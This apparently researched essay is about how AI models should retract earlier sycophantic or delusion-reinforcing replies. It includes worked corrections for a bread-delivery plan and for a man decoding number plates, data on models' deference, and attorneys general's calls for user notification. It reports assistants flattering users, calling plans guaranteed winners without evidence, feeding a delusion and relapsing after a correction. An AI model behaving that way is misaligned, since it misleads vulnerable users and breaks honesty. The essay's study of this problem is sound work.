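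A person can do things that no chatbot can, such as notice that the user has lost weight or drive him to a doctor. A little evidence also suggests that conversations with an AI and with a person can work together. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 participants talked to a chatbot and then discussed the same topic online with another person. The opposing chatbot's greater effect on opinions appeared in that later discussion. An assistant's disagreement might therefore make a user more willing to listen to a friend.

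However, each chatbot in that experiment kept to one role throughout, so we can't tell from it how people react when a supportive chatbot reverses itself. The spinach experiment by Sen and Lee is still the closest evidence on that.

An assistant that refers a user to someone else should remain available to the user. OpenAI tells the assistant never to change the subject or quit when a user wants to talk about mental health, and to support the user's ties to other people. In a crisis, the assistant can do both by helping the user write to a relative and staying available until someone answers. For a wrong sales forecast, it can just suggest an accountant.

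### Taking back too much

An assistant that discovers one serious error may retract everything it has said. Suppose it has given a user twenty pieces of advice about a business, and five were wrong. If it says "Please ignore everything I've told you," it retracts the fifteen correct pieces along with the five mistakes. A user who then finds that several of the fifteen were sound may decide the whole correction was unreliable.

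Training against sycophancy can cause a related problem. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 changed its answer | Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A credible outside source | 27% | 98% |

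Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the suggestions from credible sources. Models instructed not to defer to the user also deferred less to those sources. A model like this might resist a user's false theory but then miss the user's correct answer to its objection. After a correction, the assistant should stay willing to change its mind again for a good reason, and say what such a reason would be.

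Beliefs about the chatbot itself need particular care. In many of the cases that Nicholls and colleagues describe, the AI is the object of the delusion. The assistant can say plainly that it did not choose this user, has no past life with her and does not need rescuing, while leaving open whether it is conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 told Lee that it isn't conscious, but OpenAI treats a confident answer either way as a violation of its rules because it considers the question a matter of debate.

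### Should companies notify users?

A company could correct its users even if the assistant never does. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The attorneys general asked for better safeguards and for commitments by January 16, 2026.

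In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, attorneys general demanded that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" whom a chatbot has exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional output. The letter is not a new law, but the attorneys general argued that many of these conversations may already break existing laws.

Storyboard18 (2025) likens the proposal to the notices that companies send after a data breach. The comparison fits the duty to tell people better than it fits what the notice should say. A company can usually establish that someone stole a password. But to say that a chatbot misled a user, the company has to judge the conversation, and it will sometimes tell people with sound ideas that their ideas were suspect.

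A notice that says "Some of your recent conversations may have contained overly agreeable responses" is as vague as the typical debriefing that failed in the video study by Greenspan and Loftus. A useful notice would link to the specific replies and explain what was wrong with them. It would probably be most valuable to people whose assistant is still agreeing with them, since it reaches them from outside the chat. But they might take it as proof that the company is hiding something, so it should also suggest an independent person to ask.

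### A correction for an ordinary business idea

Suppose a user wants to deliver fresh bread to offices. The assistant has praised the plan for two weeks and calculated a monthly profit of $7,600. The user is about to sign a lease on a kitchen.

> Before you sign the lease, I need to correct my profit figure. The plan as it stands would lose about $500 a month. I left out two costs you gave me last week, $5,600 for delivering 400 boxes at $14 each and $2,500 for the kitchen. They add up to $8,100, which is more than the $7,600 I said you would make. I'm sorry. I also called this "a guaranteed winner" several times without evidence, so that shouldn't count as a reason to go ahead. Your trial results still stand. Nine of the twelve offices ordered again, which is a good sign that people like the bread. If you raised the price from $30 to $32 and kept every customer, you would make about $300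 a month. What would convince you that the price was too high? I'd also show these costs to someone who has run a delivery business, without telling them what I said about the plan.

The assistant contradicts one claim, withdraws another and keeps the part that was right. It gives no motive for its praise. The user can check the arithmetic in a minute, so they can accept the main point without trusting the assistant.

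### A correction for a user who may be delusional

An assistant will often be unsure whether a user is ill. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 700 in every million, show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Suppose an assistant recognised 90% of them and wrongly suspected 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would correctly identify 630 and wrongly suspect nearly 10,000. Signs like these would be much more common among people who have written for weeks about secret messages, but some of those people would still be writing fiction, or tired and mistaken. The correction should therefore make sense to someone who isn't ill and should not diagnose anyone.

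In this example, the assistant has spent three weeks helping a man decode messages from car number plates. He has been sleeping about three hours a night, is frightened, and plans to drive to a reservoir that the plates seemed to name.

> I'm going to stop decoding the number plates. They aren't messages to you, and I was wrong to say that they were. I came up with the key that turned them into words, and it allowed so many substitutions that almost any plate would have spelled something. The reservoir came from that key too, so please don't drive there tonight. You said you're frightened and have hardly slept this week. That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry that my replies made it worse. Could your sister come over this evening, or could you call her? You can show her this message. I'd also like you to see a doctor as soon as you can about the fear and lack of sleep, whatever you think about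 the plates. If you feel in danger, or think you might hurt yourself or someone else, please call emergency services now. Would you like to start by writing to your sister together?

This message is blunter than OpenAI's sample replies about the newscasters because the assistant has its own false statements to take back. The assistant doesn't ask the man to test the code or examine his reasons, because doing either could start the decoding again. The correction comes first because he may stop reading, though a clinician might reasonably prefer to start with his fear. If he had mentioned suicide, the offer of help should have come first.

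### How much of this rests on evidence

Nobody has tested either message. The table shows where the support for each part comes from.

| Part of the correction | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Says plainly that the claim is false, and why | Experiments on correcting false claims |
| Names the specific statements it takes back | Experiments on debriefing |
| Withdraws the praise as well | One experiment on discrediting a source, and the odds calculation |
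| Offers another explanation | Experiments on continued influence |
| Asks what would count against the belief | Experiments on considering the opposite, none with delusional users |
| Apologises once, briefly | Mostly judgement, since apologies had mixed effects on trust |
| Gives no motive for the agreement | Judgement, drawing on tests of models' self-explanations |
| Keeps what was right | Judgement |
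| Involves another person and stays in the chat | Judgement and developers' rules |

Even a well-worded correction can fail if the assistant goes back to its old replies, as Micky Small's did within minutes. Companies can make this less likely by keeping the correction in any summary of the chat and by replacing stored memories that still describe the theory as a discovery. The next time the bread seller asks about the lease, his assistant's memory should include the $500 loss instead of a note that his plan is a guaranteed winner.
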